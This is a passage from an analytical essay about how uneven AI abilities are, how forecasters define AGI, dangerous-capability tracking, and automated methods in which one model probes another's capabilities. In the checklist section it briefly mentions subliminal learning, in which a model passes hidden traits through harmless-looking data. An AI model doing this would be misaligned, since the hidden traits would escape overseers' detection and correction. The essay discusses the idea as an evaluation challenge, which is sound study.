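This is good evidence against the idea that AI must match people at ordinary work before it can surpass them at anything difficult. It is weaker evidence that the models' intelligence is strange. Human experts are uneven too, and a brilliant mathematician new to Epoch AI might also make ugly charts. FrontierMath problems also have definite answers that a computer can check, whereas much of the office work depends on taste and on knowing what colleagues want. The botched experiment is stronger evidence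 of strangeness than the averages, because few people able to solve such hard problems would overlook so simple an explanation. But scientists have sometimes mistaken faulty equipment for a discovery, so even this error isn't clearly inhuman.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, nor does an excellent score in one field show that it is good at others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about the practical uses of AI, called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". The phrase describes the unevenness well, but it still uses "AGI", the name of a stage on the old scale.

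They also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI is built differently from brains. This prediction is less certain than their claim that there will be no humanlike stage. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. If the remaining human advantages disappeared one by one, AI would surpass people at everything without going through a humanlike stage.

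### Milestones that wait for the last job

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends heavily on which human abilities the definition requires. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. It defines AGI as a system on sale to the public that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human workers.

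The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that it happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of prediction. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Since they gave an 80% chance that it happens this century, their answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

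Defining AGI as mastery of every occupation makes it a late milestone. If AI mastered 200 occupations at a steady rate between 2028 and 2048, it would master half of them by 2038 and 95% by 2047, but it would not count as AGI until it mastered the last one in 2048. An ability that isn't part of any occupation, such as Birch's skill with the power grid, would not bring that date forward.

Other abilities have come much sooner than forecasters expected. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these seven problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Spread evenly over 15 years, the 60% would give about a 4% chance in the first year. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026,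 about a year after the paper appeared. Linford (2026) reported in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* that volunteer mathematicians certified the proof within a day, after dozens of people had run it through the checking software.

Forecasters had also underestimated AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal performance that AI achieved in July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. In the 2026 survey, experts predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR announced that an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

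In all these examples, progress was faster than forecast, and a list of overly optimistic forecasts might look different. The examples also all concern things people do. Forecasters can't give a date for an ability nobody has named, so forecasts, like tests, are biased towards human-like milestones. But the examples show that a late date for human-level AI is a poor guide to when powerful abilities will arrive. A government that took a forecast of 2050 to mean it would face no problems before then would have been wrong about mathematics by more than 20 years.

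Forecasters can avoid some of this delay by choosing a narrower milestone. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The milestone still refers to a human job, but AI can reach it without also being a good lawyer.

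### Checklists of dangerous abilities

Developers test new models for abilities that could cause serious harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before 2025, such a list would not have led anyone to look for subliminal learning, in which a model passes on hidden traits through harmless-looking data. A model that could do this might well be dangerous.

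The tracked categories have one advantage over a list of human faculties: they describe things a system might do rather than ways of thinking. If a model could break into a bank's network using an ability nobody had named, a realistic hacking test could still catch it. The categories and their tests would miss a harm nobody had thought of, or an ability the model had no reason to use during the test.

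### Letting one model explore another

One response is to let a machine write the tests. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, used one language model, the "scientist", to investigate another, the "subject". The two can be copies of the same model. The scientist repeats the same steps thousands of times:

1. It looks at a random sample of earlier tasks from an archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
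2. It writes a new family of tasks as a computer program, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It also checks how easily the subject copes and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the new tasks with the most similar ones in the archive, and discards them unless they are "interestingly new".
4. The subject tries the tasks several times. The system records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness, and adds the tasks to the archive.

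With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about ten cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues that the researchers could not find online. But when it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to replace "dog". About a fifth of the scientist's proposals still counted as new at the end, so the search had not run out of new tasks.

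Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though less often on very difficult tasks, and the automatic judge was slightly too generous. Such errors affect at least one published success, in which GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three drawings. Read literally, the front view is seven units high (a square of four with a triangle of three on top), but the side view is only five. No object fits both, yet Lu and colleagues present GPT-4o's answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

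They hope the method will reveal "unknown unknowns", things that human test-writers would not think to include. It probably does find human-like abilities and failures that ordinary tests miss. It seems less likely to find anything beyond the human list, because the scientist has to think of a task, describe it in words and judge it interesting, and it learned to do all three from human writing. The 25 groups include puzzles, programming, advanced mathematics, creative writing and the interpretation of legal texts, which are mostly subjects that universities teach.

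Lu and colleagues also tried a different scientist, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with GPT-4o still as the subject. It produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, many of them odder. One was to design a language for an underwater species that navigates by echolocation. Human science-fiction writers do this sort of thing, though it sounds alien. GPT-4o had the same abilities in both experiments, so the different results came from the change of scientist. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists, which would widen the search. But models trained on similar text may all find the same abilities, so agreement between them wouldn't show that little was left to find.

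Later methods change parts of this procedure. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) has a language model divide a field into separate capabilities, then tests those likely to be most informative. This saves effort, but the search stays within a field that a person chose. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) creates new tasks and also creates new models by merging existing ones. It keeps a growing collection of these models, which together outperformed larger models while using less memory. Nobody decides in advance what each merged model should be good at, so this method has a better chance of producing an unfamiliar skill. But the tasks are still in ordinary language, so the system would probably overlook a skill that helped with none of them.

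*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends giving a system one or a few long tasks and having people read the record of what it did. Examples include playing a Pokémon game and writing a compiler, which is software that turns code into instructions a computer can run. Someone who reads the whole record may notice an ability that the task wasn't meant to test and that a single score would hide.

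A search for abilities outside the human list needs a way to recognise success without anyone understanding how the system succeeded. Medical records already provide one. A program that tested whether each entry in patients' files could be predicted from each kind of scan would have found that retinas reveal a person's sex, even if no doctor or language model had suggested checking. Nobody would need to name the ability first, although the program could find only patterns connected with facts that people had recorded.

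### Why people still need a human threshold

Human level is still a useful threshold, because most decisions about AI concern things that people do. Once Fable 5.1 could make acceptable charts in Epoch AI's own test, the staff began to automate that step. Courts often judge professionals by what a competent colleague would have done, and they will need a similar standard when an AI gives medical or legal advice. Many risks also depend on how AI compares with people. A model that can do the work of an expert virologist is dangerous partly because few people can do that work now.

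People can also measure a threshold set at human level. If a law required developers to stop training a model once it had a faculty with no human counterpart, regulators would have no test to apply, and lawyers could argue for years about whether subliminal learning counted. A law that used a professional virologist's work as the threshold would be hard to enforce too, but evaluators could at least give the model and some virologists the same tasks.

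Even people who criticise the usual lists of jobs tend to replace them with other human work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose fields to test by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations, and they prefer fields where the most advanced models will matter most. Their 206 tasks cover areas such as chip design, finance, law and biology, all of which already employ people.

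This is a strong case for using human thresholds where a decision depends on human work, but it doesn't require anyone to wait for human level before acting. A law could also base a threshold on results, such as whether a system can shut down a power grid, and test for that regardless of how the system does it or whether any person could do the same.

Comparison with humans is less helpful in deciding how people should treat AI. The most intelligent creatures we know can also suffer, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a strange intelligence may not combine the two. A system could be far better than us at mathematics and feel nothing, so its intelligence alone would not show that it deserves moral consideration. Its lack of humanlike abilities would not show that it felt nothing, either.
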